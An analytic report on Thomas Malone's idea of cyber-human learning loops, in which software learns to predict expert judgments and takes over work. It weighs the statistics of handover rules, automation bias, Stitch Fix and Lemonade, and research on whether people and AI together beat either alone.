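# Thomas W. Malone's cyber-human learning loops

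## What Malone means by a learning loop

A cyber-human learning loop is a cycle in which a machine learns from people's judgments, proposes judgments of its own, and takes on more of the work as people agree with it. The idea comes from Thomas W. Malone, who teaches at the MIT Sloan School of Management and is the founding director of MIT's Center for Collective Intelligence. In his 2018 book *Superminds*, Malone argued that groups have produced almost all human achievements and that computers can now make those groups much smarter. The loop is a small part of that argument and depends on its vocabulary.

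### Superminds and two kinds of intelligence

Malone's basic unit is the supermind, which *How Human-Computer ‘Superminds’ Are Redefining the Future of Work* (MIT Sloan Management Review, May 2018) defines as "a group of individuals acting together in ways that seem intelligent". The individuals need not be people. In *Superminds*, an interview for Deloitte's magazine, Malone told Guszcza and Schwartz (2019) that a group of computers alone could have collective intelligence, and so could bees, ants or even bacteria. His slides for a later talk, *Human-Computer Collaboration* (Malone, 2019), sort superminds by how they reach decisions: hierarchies delegate them to individuals, democracies vote, markets add up the separate agreements of buyers and sellers, communities go by informal consensus, and ecosystems follow the law of the jungle.

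Malone takes intelligence to be the ability to achieve goals. He includes the word "seem" because nobody can always tell what a group's goals are, so whether a group counts as intelligent depends on the goals an observer attributes to it. This makes the definition very broad. Calling a company a supermind doesn't imply that its computers help it. In *Shaping a collaborative future*, an interview in Asian Management Insights, Malone acknowledged that computers can also make superminds "more stupid", as when fake news influences voters.

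He then distinguishes two kinds of intelligence. Specialized intelligence is the ability to achieve specific goals effectively in a given environment. For a group, he calls this effectiveness. General intelligence is the ability to achieve many different goals in different environments, which he calls versatility or adaptability. An entity with general intelligence has to be good at learning new kinds of tasks as well as doing the ones it knows.

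In 2018 Malone thought that people had general intelligence and machines had only the specialized kind. All AI was specialized, he wrote in MIT Sloan Management Review: the IBM program that beat people at the quiz game *Jeopardy!* could not play tic-tac-toe, and no computer could converse sensibly on as many topics as an ordinary five-year-old. Two years later Malone, Rus and Laubacher (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work*, described the language model GPT-3 as a step toward general AI, because it could do many tasks for which nobody had explicitly trained it. The comparison with a five-year-old no longer holds, and by the time of the Asian Management Insights interview, Malone was crediting ChatGPT with intelligent conversation on "an amazing range of topics". His definitions still hold well enough, but the division of labour he drew from them, in which people supply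 the general intelligence and machines the specialized kind, has become less secure.

By Malone's definition, a program that learns to predict one kind of expert judgment is gaining specialized intelligence. The group around it doesn't necessarily become more adaptable, and could plausibly get faster at a fixed task while getting worse at noticing that the task has changed.

### Five cognitive processes

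According to Malone, an intelligent entity, whether a person, a computer or a group, needs some or all of five cognitive processes: creating possibilities for action, deciding which to take, sensing the outside world, remembering the past, and learning from experience. In slides for an MIT talk, which share the title of his book *Superminds*, Malone (2018) applied this list to corporate strategic planning and gave one technique for each process.

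| Process | Technique on the slides | How it would serve strategic planning |
|---|---|---|
| Create | Contest webs | Linked online contests let many employees propose strategies for brands, business units and the whole company |
| Decide | Prediction markets | People trade shares in forecasts, and the price serves as an estimate of probability |
| Sense | Big data | The company analyses customer comments, price experiments and the like |
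| Remember | Generic strategies | Software suggests stock moves, such as outsourcing, that have served others in similar situations |
| Learn | Cyber-human learning loops | Machines learn to predict how experts would evaluate a strategy |

Learning differs from the other four because it is how a group gets better at them. In the Asian Management Insights interview, Malone explained that a group has to decide before it acts, and that it usually needs a few options to decide among. It can produce options and choose among them better if it senses the world and remembers the past. If it is "really smart", it can also "learn to do all these things better over time". A planning group that learned in this full sense would get better, from one round to the next, at producing options, choosing among them, reading its market and recalling what had worked.

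Malone's general principle is that learning improves sensing, remembering, creating and deciding, but the learning loop he describes improves only deciding. The article gives two examples under the heading of learning. One is to track, over years, how early and how accurately different people predict technological breakthroughs, and then to ask the best of them to take a second look at "crazy" ideas that others would throw out. The other is the learning loop. Both are ways of judging ideas that somebody has already had, so they improve deciding. His software for remembering would also rely on experience, because it would carry a strategy that succeeded in one setting over to another, and someone would first have to note the success. But Malone does not describe a loop for sensing or creating.

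### From humans in the loop to computers in the group

Malone's use of "loop" could be confused with an older engineering phrase he dislikes, keeping "humans in the loop". He told Guszcza and Schwartz that this phrase usually means computers will do almost everything, with some people around in case something goes wrong. He would start with people working in groups, who already do most things, and ask where a computer would help them. In an excerpt from the book, he describes this as a move from "putting humans in the loop to putting computers in the group".

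The slogan draws on an idea from Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, who pictured the mind as a society of many small agents, none of them very intelligent, that produce intelligence together. Malone uses the *Jeopardy!* program to show how this might work. When the program was asked which president gave full recognition to Communist China, some of its agents proposed presidents, others searched encyclopedias, and others weighed the evidence and in effect voted, until the program settled on Jimmy Carter. Malone adds that some of the agents could be human, and that people can build such a mixed society without waiting for general AI. He also thinks people underrate a much simpler use of computers, which is to connect human minds to one another on a very large scale with little AI. He calls this hyperconnectivity.

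What would the computers do in the group? Malone gives four roles, in order of how much control the machine has.

A tool, such as a spreadsheet, does what its user tells it to do. An assistant takes some initiative toward goals that someone else has set. At the clothing retailer Stitch Fix, one of Malone's examples in MIT Sloan Management Review, algorithms use customers' questionnaires to pick out promising items, and human stylists choose the final five. The stylists use facts the software cannot yet handle, such as whether the customer is dressing for a baby shower or a business meeting. A peer works alongside people at the same job. The insurer Lemonade's chatbot, AI Jim, pays a claim almost instantly if it meets certain parameters and otherwise refers it to a human colleague. A manager delegates, directs, evaluates or coordinates. Traffic lights already do this. So did CrowdForge, an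 experimental system that had some online workers outline an encyclopedia article, others collect facts and others write paragraphs, and then assembled the result. Independent readers preferred these articles to ones by a single writer.

The roles are not sharply separated. Guszcza described to Malone the software that Deloitte builds for insurance underwriters and claims adjusters. It completes the simplest cases alone, may need a person to clarify some inputs in moderately complex ones, and leaves people more time for the most complex. Malone called this "a great example of an assistant", but he classes AI Jim as a peer even though it divides the work in much the same way.

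Malone does not say which role a machine plays in a learning loop, but by his own descriptions the role would change. A program that suggests a verdict and waits for the expert's answer is an assistant. Once it no longer waits, it looks more like AI Jim. This puts the loop in some tension with the slogan. The loop begins with a human group and adds a computer, as he recommends, but the better it works, the less the experts have to do with that particular judgment, and an organization would have to put people back to catch the program's mistakes. Malone's answer, as far as he gives one, is that people would still take part elsewhere in the process.

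### Where the phrase appears

Malone's fullest statement on loops is four sentences in his May 2018 article. In the first, he calls them "another intriguing possibility" and describes loops that start with human experts evaluating strategies by hand and then "gradually automate more and more of the work" as machines get better at predicting the experts' judgments. The other three illustrate this with a program that learns which product strategies the experts at Procter & Gamble tend to reject. Someone who worked on the text posted its opening online under the heading *Learned a lot working on this book adaptation*, so the article is adapted from the book rather than a later development of it.

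In the article, Malone writes only "learning loops", in quotation marks. The longer phrase, "Cyber-human learning loops", appears in the slides of the 2018 talk, beside the word "Learn". On the next slide, Malone calls the whole planning diagram "A cyber-human strategy machine", and on the slide after that, "A problem-solving supermind".

The learning loop is one part of a larger strategy machine. In MIT Sloan Management Review, Malone imagines consulting firms running the machine as a service, with experts on call and software to automate parts of the work. It might generate and evaluate millions of strategies for a single company, and managers would choose among the handful that remained. A loop is appealing at that scale because no panel of experts could read millions of proposals. Malone notes that Martin Reeves and Daichi Ueda had described a somewhat similar "integrated strategy machine",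 and says that his own account focuses more on how large numbers of people could take part and on the specific roles of people and machines.

In the book, Malone discusses learning and strategic planning separately. "Smarter learning" closes the part on how superminds can think more intelligently, and "Corporate strategic planning" opens the next part, on how they can help solve problems. The article combines the two subjects, so its only learning loop is one that evaluates strategies. Malone (2019) returned to strategy in *How can human-computer "superminds" develop business strategies?*, a chapter in Jordi Canals's collection *The Future of Management in an Artificial Intelligence-based World*, where he draws broader lessons from the planning example. According to the abstract, what matters most is how smart the people and computers are together, and the most important uses of computers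 will probably lie in letting the two do things "better together than either could do alone". The chapter's keywords include the strategy machine but not learning loops.

Malone's learning loop is a design proposal, not an account of what any company has done. He introduces the Procter & Gamble material with the warning that his ideas are "just that: possibilities". He adds that he has no reason to believe the company is doing these things, though he thinks it and many others are likely to do something similar in the future. He gives no trial or measurement of a learning loop.

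### A narrow claim and a broad claim

Two different claims can go under the name of the learning loop.

The narrow claim: machines can learn to predict expert judgments and gradually automate them.

The broad claim: organizations improve fastest when people and AI systems learn from each other in repeated cycles.

The narrow claim is Malone's, and it is nearly a paraphrase of his article. The broad claim requires learning in both directions, but in his four sentences the experts teach the program, and he does not mention the experts learning anything from it. The broad claim also requires evidence that an organization improves fastest this way. To show that, one would have to follow the organization over several rounds and compare its progress with that of organizations that automated fully, or that trained their people and did not change their machines.

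Some of Malone's remarks come close to the broad claim. The closest is the sentence that opens his discussion of learning in MIT Sloan Management Review, where he writes that a system used over time can help a supermind learn from what it has done and so become "more and more effective". This claim is about improvement over time in the whole group, including its people, but it makes no comparison. The 2019 chapter compares people and computers together with either alone, but only on how well they perform, not on how quickly they improve. Malone and colleagues wrote in 2020 that the "most promising uses" of AI would have people and computers working together, which ranks uses of AI but doesn't address rates of learning.

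SoBrief's *Superminds*, a third-party summary of the book, goes further. It lists "Cyber-Human Learning Loops" among the main themes and describes a cycle in which algorithms suggest improvements and humans implement them. People in such a cycle might well learn from the machine, but this is the summarizer's wording, and it makes no claim about speed. The word "fastest" has no source in Malone's article, slides or interviews, and the broad claim goes beyond them too. It may still be true, but it needs evidence from elsewhere and should not be attributed to Malone.

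## How a loop hands work from experts to a machine

Malone explains the learning loop through an imagined case at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble. In three sentences, he describes a complete procedure for moving a judgment from people to software, including the point at which the software works without their input.

### The Procter & Gamble case

In MIT Sloan Management Review, Malone describes Procter & Gamble as generally competing on quality rather than price. Experts who evaluate its product strategies therefore usually reject those that depend on low prices. At first, they judge each proposal themselves. A machine-learning program with access to their verdicts learns the pattern and begins to suggest rejecting new low-price proposals. The experts agree or disagree with each suggestion. If they agree "enough times", Malone writes, the program might filter out such proposals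 without their review.

The program learns to predict the experts' verdicts. It does not learn whether a rejected strategy would have succeeded, and it may not learn why the experts rejected it. Suppose they rejected a cheap detergent because it would take customers from Tide, the company's premium brand. A program trained only on proposals and verdicts could predict such rejections correctly for years, then reject a cheap detergent in a country where the company sells no detergent, even though the experts' reason would not apply there.

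The suggestions would show the experts how regularly they reject low prices, which might lead someone to ask whether the habit still makes sense. But the program bases its suggestions on the experts' own past verdicts, so they contain no new information about customers or competitors. Most of the learning in this example is the program learning from the experts. After the handover, the experts no longer see low-price proposals, so the program gets no new verdicts on them and stops learning about them unless someone arranges for the learning to continue.

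### Rereading what the filter rejects

Malone's other proposal for learning would partly make up for this by tracking who foresees breakthroughs early and asking those people to reread rejected ideas. His example is the personal computer. When Steve Jobs and Bill Gates were first playing with such machines in the 1970s, most people had no idea how important they would become, and a program trained on typical expert opinion would presumably have filtered the idea out. The tracking proposal scores people by what later happened, whereas the loop scores a program by whether experts agree with it.

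Some evidence suggests that the tracking could work. *Building a More Intelligent Enterprise*, an MIT Sloan Management Review article that the psychologist Phil Tetlock co-wrote, describes a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, started in 2011. Five research teams competed to improve probability judgments about geopolitical events, such as countries leaving the eurozone. Tetlock's team won, partly by identifying people who consistently forecast better than others. The article recommends that companies keep "prediction banks", records of who forecast what, and perhaps give more weight to people with good records.

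Predictions of breakthroughs are harder to score than predictions of eurozone exits. Breakthroughs are rare and can take decades to confirm, so a company would have only a few results per person, and many good records would be due to luck. If 1,000 employees each guessed at random on five yes-or-no questions, about 31 would get all five right. Scoring people on how early they spotted a breakthrough also rewards anyone who is enthusiastic about everything, unless the company counts their false alarms too.

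### Rules, labels and approvals

Malone contrasts a learning loop with a hand-written rule, in which programmers would explicitly tell the software to filter out low-price strategies. In the loop, the program finds the pattern in the experts' verdicts. The two differ mainly in where the filter comes from, because once a learned filter runs without new verdicts, it is about as fixed as a written rule, and it may be harder to inspect.

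In active learning, a standard machine-learning technique, the program chooses which cases people label, usually the ones it is least sure about. Malone's program doesn't choose cases for people to label. It makes suggestions on the proposals that are easy for it to classify, then stops requesting human input on those. The two methods could be combined so that the program filters routine proposals and sends unusual ones to the experts, but it would have to identify the unusual ones. It would not flag a cheap product that looks ordinary on paper but deserves acceptance.

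A process in which a person approves the results is a loop only if the system learns from that person's corrections. KMWorld's *Humans in Loops, Flows, and Dialogues* gives the example of an AI that predicts which cells in a biopsy are precancerous. If a doctor only reviews the result and signs it off, nothing changes for the next patient. In the better version, the system also learns from the identifications that the doctor corrects.

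### Stitch Fix and Lemonade

Malone uses Stitch Fix as an example of the assistant and Lemonade as an example of the peer. He presents neither as a learning loop, but Stitch Fix comes much closer to being one.

In Stitch Fix's main service, stylists choose from what the algorithms recommend, and the client keeps some items, returns the rest and comments on each, according to the company's online tour of its algorithms. The software therefore learns from outcomes as well as from experts. Stitch Fix's *2025 Form 10-K* (2025) says the company computes the probability that each client will keep each garment. Stylists also receive the clients' comments, and the company studies how stylists make decisions in order to improve both the algorithms and the stylists' training. Feedback therefore runs in both directions, at least by design. But stylists still make the final choice in this service, and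 the company employed 1,710 of them in August 2025.

The handover happened in a newer service, Freestyle, where clients see the algorithms' recommendations directly. Gardiol (2022), in *Experts in-the-Loop at Stitch Fix*, describes how stylists stayed involved. Each day the company collects a random sample of the machine-made outfits that clients saw, and stylists grade them against set criteria. The company uses the grades to train a model that estimates how likely an outfit is to have a problem, and can check outfits with this model before clients see them. This is very nearly Malone's loop, except that the experts keep grading after the machine has taken over.

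Stylists also put together outfits from the current stock, because training data becomes outdated as tastes and inventory change. When the company trained its algorithm on these outfits, its internal quality measure rose by 14%, and customer measures including revenue also rose. The quality measure is based on the stylists' grades, so the 14% rise mainly shows that stylists liked the algorithm's outfits more. The customer measures are better evidence that the outfits improved, but Gardiol gives no figures for them and does not report whether the stylists improved.

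At Lemonade, the handover from experts to machine is clearer, but the loop is much less visible. In a 2016 post that Malone cites, Lemonade said its team had spent months learning how people at older insurers handled claims, and had used that knowledge to build its claims bot, AI Jim. The company used its claims algorithms only to decide whether to handle a claim automatically. By the end of 2025, according to Lemonade's *2025 Form 10-K*, it had automated roughly 55% of its claims. AI Jim passes a claim to human claims experts if it has no authority to settle it or if the claim raises concerns. The filing states in general terms that the platform learns from the data it generates, but doesn't describe using claims experts' decisions to train the bot. A company can automate more and more work this way without running a learning loop.

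Lemonade also automates the opposite decision from Malone's program, which would reject proposals on its own. In the 2016 account, AI Jim accepts claims on its own and leaves the doubtful ones to people. Lemonade (2021) promised never to let AI reject claims automatically, because AI had "been shown to have biases across different communities". It was responding to criticism of a since-deleted tweet, quoted in Input's *Lemonade swears it totally isn't using AI for phrenology*, in which it had boasted that its AI checked customers' claim videos for signs of fraud and could pick up "non-verbal cues". Lemonade explained that it had meant facial recognition, which flags claims that one person submits under different identities so that human investigators can review them.

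### How many agreements are enough?

The handover rule determines when the machine starts acting without expert input. Malone's rule is "enough times", but he doesn't give a number. The worked example below comes from this report, not from Malone, and its figures are illustrative.

Suppose that 1 low-price proposal in 100 should be accepted, that these exceptions turn up at random, and that experts always recognise them. The program suggests rejecting every low-price proposal, and takes over once experts have agreed with it 50 times in a row. The chance that the first 50 proposals contain no exception is 0.99^50, or about 61%, and in that case the program would take over before anyone had seen it make a mistake. It would then discard about 100 good proposals in every 10,000 low-price ones it filtered.

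To show with 95% confidence that the exception rate is below 1%, the company would need 299 agreements without an exception, about six times as many. This is the smallest *n* for which 0.99^*n*, the probability of seeing no exceptions in *n* cases if the rate were 1%, is below 0.05.

Even this assumes that the company fixes the sample in advance. If the program restarts its count after each disagreement, it will eventually get its run of 50, no matter how poor the filter is. With 1 exception in every 20 proposals, that run would take about 240 proposals on average. A better rule would count every disagreement in a sample of fixed size.

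The rule also doesn't account for the cost of a mistake. Let *c* be the cost of one expert review, *L* the loss from discarding a good proposal, and *e* the share of proposals that are good. Automation saves *c* on every proposal and loses *L* on a fraction *e* of them, so it saves money overall only when *e* is less than *c*/*L*. If a review costs $200 and a good strategy is worth $1 million, *e* must be below 1 in 5,000. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 15,000 consecutive agreements, which no company is likely to collect.

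This calculation is a little unfair to Malone because it compares the filter with experts who read everything. He imagines millions of proposals, most of which no expert would ever read. A filter that loses 1 good idea in 100 rejections could still be better than a panel that reads only a small fraction of the proposals. A handover is therefore not ruled out, but a run of agreement between the filter and the experts is weak evidence about rare exceptions, which may be the most valuable ideas in strategy.

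### When agreement misleads

The example assumed that experts catch every exception. But people tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when they would have decided differently on their own, which is called automation bias. This is especially harmful in a learning loop, where agreement counts as evidence that the program is right. If experts approve half the wrong suggestions, the rate of visible exceptions falls from 1% to 0.5%, and the chance of 50 straight agreements rises from 61% to about 78% (0.995^50). The run of agreements needed for 95% confidence doubles to about 598. The bias may also get worse during the run, since someone who has just approved 40 sensible suggestions has little reason to read the next one closely.

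The natural remedy is blind review, in which experts record a verdict before they see the program's. This would stop the program's suggestion from influencing the evidence, but it uses up some of the time the program was meant to save, so a company might use it only on a random sample. It would not correct mistakes that the experts would make anyway. It also would not address slower changes, such as bias that grows over repeated rounds or skills that experts lose through disuse. Researchers have studied both in experiments.

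A deeper problem is that rejected ideas produce no results. Procter & Gamble can learn how a strategy performs only by trying it, just as a bank can learn whether a borrower repays only by making the loan. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, in which earlier decisions determine which cases have outcomes. If the experts are wrong about low prices, the strategies they accept will not reveal the error or correct the program, even after more rounds of the loop.

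Random audits and trials are the usual answer. In an audit, experts reread a random sample of what the program filtered out, which is fairly cheap. If the filter had rejected 10,000 proposals and experts reread 500 of them, at the 1% rate they would expect to find about five exceptions, with less than a 1% chance of finding none. People with a record of spotting breakthroughs early would be good readers for such a sample, although Malone does not connect his two proposals in this way. An audit yields only opinions, so to learn whether customers would buy a rejected product, the company has to sell it to some of them in a trial. Stitch Fix can show a client a doubtful outfit at very little cost, but a product launch costs far more, so Procter & Gamble could afford only a few trials, probably small ones such as a test in one region or an online price experiment.

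Decades of research on statistical models of expert judgment suggests that a program that imitates experts need not copy their errors. In an early study described in MIT Sloan Management Review's article on intelligent enterprises, researchers asked corn judges to rate 500 ears of corn and predict their prices. They then built a simple scoring model from the cues the judges called most important, such as ear length and kernel weight. The model nearly always did better than the judges. Banks had similar results with models of their loan officers.

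A model that imitates an expert can outperform that expert because people are inconsistent. They get tired or bored, and they give different answers to the same question. When nine radiologists assessed 96 cases of suspected stomach ulcers twice, a week apart, 23% of their second assessments differed from the first. The model applies the expert's usual policy every time, without these random lapses. Modeling an expert this way is known as bootstrapping, and it's the best support for the narrow claim that machines can learn to predict expert judgments and take them over.

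Because experts are inconsistent, a perfect record of agreement between them and a program is also rather suspicious. If experts departed at random from their usual verdict in just 1 case in 20, a program that always gave their usual verdict would agree with them 50 times in a row only about 8% of the time. Unless the cases are very easy, a long run of agreement may mean that the experts have stopped judging for themselves.

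Bootstrapping removes random error but not error that the experts share. If everyone at Procter & Gamble wrongly dismisses low prices, a model of their judgment will dismiss them more reliably than they do. Nobody can later check the reviewers' predictions about strategies they rejected, as somebody could with the predictions of the corn judges and loan officers. An inconsistent panel will occasionally let a cheap product through by accident, and the company might learn from its sales, but a consistent filter would remove that chance.

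## Whether people and machines together beat automation alone

A learning loop that works leaves experts with less and less to do, yet Malone thinks organizations should mostly combine people with machines rather than replace them. In 2020, Malone and colleagues advised businesses to apply AI "to work with people in achieving new or better outcomes". The reasoning runs through much of his writing and has four steps:

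1. People and machines have different strengths.
2. An organization can divide its work so that each does the parts it does better.
3. The combination then outperforms both people alone and machines alone.
4. So organizations gain more from combining people and machines than from replacing people.

People and machines with different strengths don't necessarily do better together. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) state in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* that somebody must also know which part of the work to give to whom. Whether a combination is worth using also depends on costs. One that is slightly more accurate than the machine alone may not be worth an expert's salary, while a slightly less accurate one may be worth keeping if people catch rare and very expensive mistakes. Most experiments on this question measure only performance.

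### Better than people, or better than both

Human-AI synergy means that people and AI together outperform both people alone and AI alone. Human augmentation means only that people do better with AI than without it. An organization deciding whether to automate needs to know whether there is synergy, because an AI can help people a lot and still do better without them.

Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment in which people and AI together did worse than the AI alone on one task and better on another. The experimenters changed the task but kept the interface, the pool of participants and the AI's accuracy (73%) the same. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, so the AI helped them a great deal but would have done better by itself. People identified birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI, which is synergy because the combination beat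 both people alone and the AI alone.

Some of the best-known evidence for working with AI measures only augmentation, or whether people do better with AI than without it. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 791 professionals at Procter & Gamble, the company in Malone's imagined loop, to spend a day on real product problems, alone or in pairs, with or without a tool built on GPT-4. Each pair had one commercial specialist and one from research and development. Expert evaluators scored the proposals without knowing who had used AI. Compared with individuals without AI, pairs without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher, individuals with AI 0.37 higher, and pairs with AI 0.39 higher. One person with AI therefore did about as well as two people without it. The proposals written with AI were more than twice as long, which may have impressed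 the evaluators.

The experiment didn't test GPT-4 alone on the same problems, so the results don't show how much the professionals added to what it would have proposed by itself. Each participant or pair wrote five ideas and chose one to develop. The AI raised the average quality of the ideas, but pairs with AI picked their own best idea roughly 37% of the time, compared with about half the time for pairs without it. Malone's loop automates choosing ideas but not generating them, which is where the AI helped in this experiment.

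### The average result

In the 2024 meta-analysis, the first large test of synergy, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 that reported scores for people alone, the AI alone and the combination. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) describes their successor to it, which covers only generative AI and updates itself as new papers appear. Both use Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation. The ranges below are 95% confidence intervals.

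| | 2024 meta-analysis | AutoAnalysis, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI studied | Mostly not generative | Generative only |
| Evidence | 370 effect sizes, 106 experiments | 1,955 effect sizes, 420 papers |
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | +0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

On average, AI helped people, but people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Malone told MIT Sloan that "many people would have assumed the combination would be quite a bit better". The newer synergy figure is based on only 171 effect sizes, because fewer than one in ten in the newer literature include a score for the AI alone. The loss shrank to −0.20 when Vaccaro and colleagues removed outlying experiments.

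The average in the 2024 data includes both losses and gains. Combinations did worse on decision tasks, where people chose among fixed options (*g* = −0.27), and better on creation tasks, where they produced open-ended content (*g* = 0.19). The gain on creation tasks is based on only 34 effect sizes and could be zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant. A learning loop is a decision task, the kind on which combinations did worse, because the experts and the program decide whether to reject a proposal.

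Whether people or the AI performed better alone mattered even more. When people outperformed the AI, combining the two produced synergy (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). Malone and his coauthors explain that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the machine, as in the bird example.

Early in a loop, the program has learned little, and the experts can gain from its suggestions without being misled very often. If the loop succeeds, the program will probably overtake them, and their continued review would then tend to lower accuracy. This supports handing work over to the machine, as Malone's loop does, more than keeping people and machines together on the same judgment. The evidence is indirect, since the experiments compare different tasks rather than following one task over time. In strategy,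 it would also be hard to tell when the program had overtaken the experts.

Malone and his co-authors reply that researchers have mostly tested the wrong arrangements. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task in advance, as Malone proposes in the second step of his argument. Their average effect was *g* = 0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87, which is too wide to show whether this arrangement helps. In the 2026 data, combinations with some division of labour did better than other combinations on augmentation (*p* = 0.005) and synergy (*p* = 0.031). Vaccaro and colleagues treat this difference as a hypothesis for future experiments, because they tested many features without correcting for the number of tests. The difference also doesn't show that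 these combinations did better than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

A meta-analysis that requires scores for people alone and AI alone also cannot include tasks that nobody could do before, which Malone's 2020 brief anticipated.

### Pooling judgments and taking advice

Malone's early evidence for synergy came from prediction markets, in which no participant had the final say. In *Making Business Predictions by Combining Human and Machine Intelligence in Prediction Markets*, Nagar and Malone (2011) had people and AI agents bet in the same market on whether the next play in an American football game would be a run or a pass. The mixed markets made more accurate and more robust predictions than markets of only people or only machines. Malone was still presenting the result in his 2018 slides.

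A market pools judgments, so no trader has to decide whether to believe the machine, and errors partly cancel if people and programs make different ones. More recent medical research found the same effect in a comparison of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. According to the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, groups that mixed people and AI systems were more accurate than either kind alone because the two made systematically different errors.

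As machines improve, averaging their forecasts with people's can stop helping. If two forecasters make independent errors and neither is biased, their simple average beats the better one only while the worse one's mean squared error is less than three times as large. Beyond that point, whoever combines the forecasts would have to give the people's less weight and estimate how much less.

Taking advice is harder to get right than pooling. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) models a worker who has some evidence of her own and receives a recommendation from an AI. It extends *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026), which the same team published in February. The central quantity is overlap, the share of the AI's evidence that the worker already has. A worker who allowed for the overlap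 and weighed everything correctly would never do worse than either partner alone. But people often count repeated evidence as new, a mistake known as correlation neglect. *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively* (Zewe, 2026) gives the example of a radiologist who takes the AI's agreement as confirmation of a wrong diagnosis.

Let *λ* be the overlap, and let capability measure how much evidence each partner holds. For a worker who ignores the overlap and trusts the AI fully, the model gives two thresholds:

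- The AI helps her only if its capability is at least 2*λ* − 1 times her own.
- The AI does better without her once its capability exceeds (1 + √(1 + 8*λ*)) / 4*λ* times her own.

Suppose she is right 76% of the time alone. With an overlap of 50%, these formulas imply that the pair is more accurate than either partner alone as long as the AI's own accuracy is below about 82%. With an overlap of 90%, the AI's accuracy has to be between about 74% and 77%. A weaker AI lowers her accuracy by less than one percentage point, and a stronger one is more accurate alone than the pair.

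A program that learns from experts' verdicts, using the same proposals they read, probably has little evidence that they lack. When their evidence overlaps completely, the range in which the pair beats both the program and the experts disappears. The model leaves out the random inconsistency in experts' judgments, which can make a program more accurate than the experts it imitates, but that is a reason to let the program decide rather than advise.

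In real data, Kong and colleagues found that people mainly gave the AI's evidence too little weight, rather than double-counting it. In the ChatBench experiment, online workers answered multiple-choice questions, saw an AI's response and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 61% to 82%. Workers with GPT-4o reached 85.1%, but GPT-4o alone scored 88.4%. Workers with a much weaker model, Llama-3.1-8b, did about as well as the model alone. The estimated overlap was only 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama, so there was little to double-count. Workers gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of the weight it deserved. In a simulation, a rule that weighed the evidence better raised the GPT-4o group's accuracy to 87.7%, still just below that of GPT-4o alone.

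None of these studies tests a learning loop over many rounds. Procter & Gamble's professionals worked with AI for a day, and the models in ChatBench did not learn from the workers' answers. In a loop, the program would change with every batch of verdicts, and the experts' skills might change too. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that their averages don't establish how working with AI affects learning, skill retention or organizational performance.

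### Who supplies the general intelligence

In Malone's account of what people and machines each do well, people supply the general intelligence. In 2018 he expected general AI only after "quite a few decades", and the 2020 brief put complete, human-level AI "at least many decades away". The case for combining people and computers rested partly on this forecast, since the brief uses "therefore" to introduce its preference for having them work together.

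Complete human-level AI had not arrived by December 2026, so the forecast has not strictly failed. But the contrast between general people and specialized machines largely no longer holds, as Malone's own research illustrates. People searched the literature, read the papers and extracted the numbers for the 2024 meta-analysis, whereas agents built on OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-6 models did this work for AutoAnalysis. The agents screened 15,495 records, selected 2,403 papers for full review and took 1,955 effect sizes from the 420 that qualified. An agent built on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rechecked random samples and found no incorrect mean, standard deviation or sample size in 30 papers. The authors also checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, which they call a "sanity check" rather than a formal reliability study. They still chose the question and set the rules for including a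 study.

General-purpose models also have weaknesses that matter for judging proposals. In *Can AI Do Strategy?* (Chatterji, Csaszar and colleagues, 2026), a set of short essays debating AI's abilities in the journal *Strategy Science*, Jessica Hullman writes that AI models have become much more capable without becoming comparably more consistent, robust or well calibrated. Irrelevant details can distract them, and they can be surprisingly poor at detecting missing information. They may also define a concept accurately and then fail to apply it to examples. The studies she cites predate the models of late 2026, so some of these weaknesses may have shrunk.

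Any advantage people still have seems to lie more in dependable judgment on open-ended work than in general intelligence. It is narrower than the advantage Malone assumed, and each new generation of models could reduce it.

### Whether AI can make strategy

Malone placed his loop in strategy, which is a hard case because nobody agrees on how to tell in advance whether a strategy is good. Chatterji and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether AI can make strategy at all.

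Felipe Csaszar thinks AI can do strategy if researchers make strategy verifiable. A program can learn chess because every game ends in a result, and he proposes comparable tests for strategy, such as predicting how product launches will turn out. Malone's loop has no such result to learn from, only the experts' agreement. Csaszar's evidence has a similar weakness. He cites a study in which experienced investors rated business plans written by a language model above plans that entrepreneurs had submitted to a leading accelerator, but those ratings don't show that the plans would be profitable. For the near future he expects hybrids, and he asks a question about augmentation, which is whether people with AI will make better strategy than people without it.

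Teppo Felin answers that AI cannot do strategy, because it recombines past patterns while strategy requires new theories about the future. He argues that a language model trained on everything written by 1633 would have contradicted Galileo. This looks too strong as a general claim, because in 2023 Google DeepMind's FunSearch, which paired a language model with a program that scored its output, found a larger cap set (a pattern of points) in eight dimensions than mathematicians had. But a computer can check such a result, so the example fits Csaszar's view that verification is what matters, and it does not show that AI can pick a winning product.

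Felin's evidence about investors is more troubling for a learning loop. He cites Bonelli's study of venture capitalists who adopted machine learning and similar tools. They shifted toward companies that resembled past successes and became less likely to back the unusual ones that turned into rare, major successes. He also cites Gius, who found that disagreement among judges was the best predictor of a start-up's success. A program that learns only the panel's usual verdict loses that information, and a handover rule that counts agreements doesn't take it into account. An organization could send contested proposals to people, however confident the program is.

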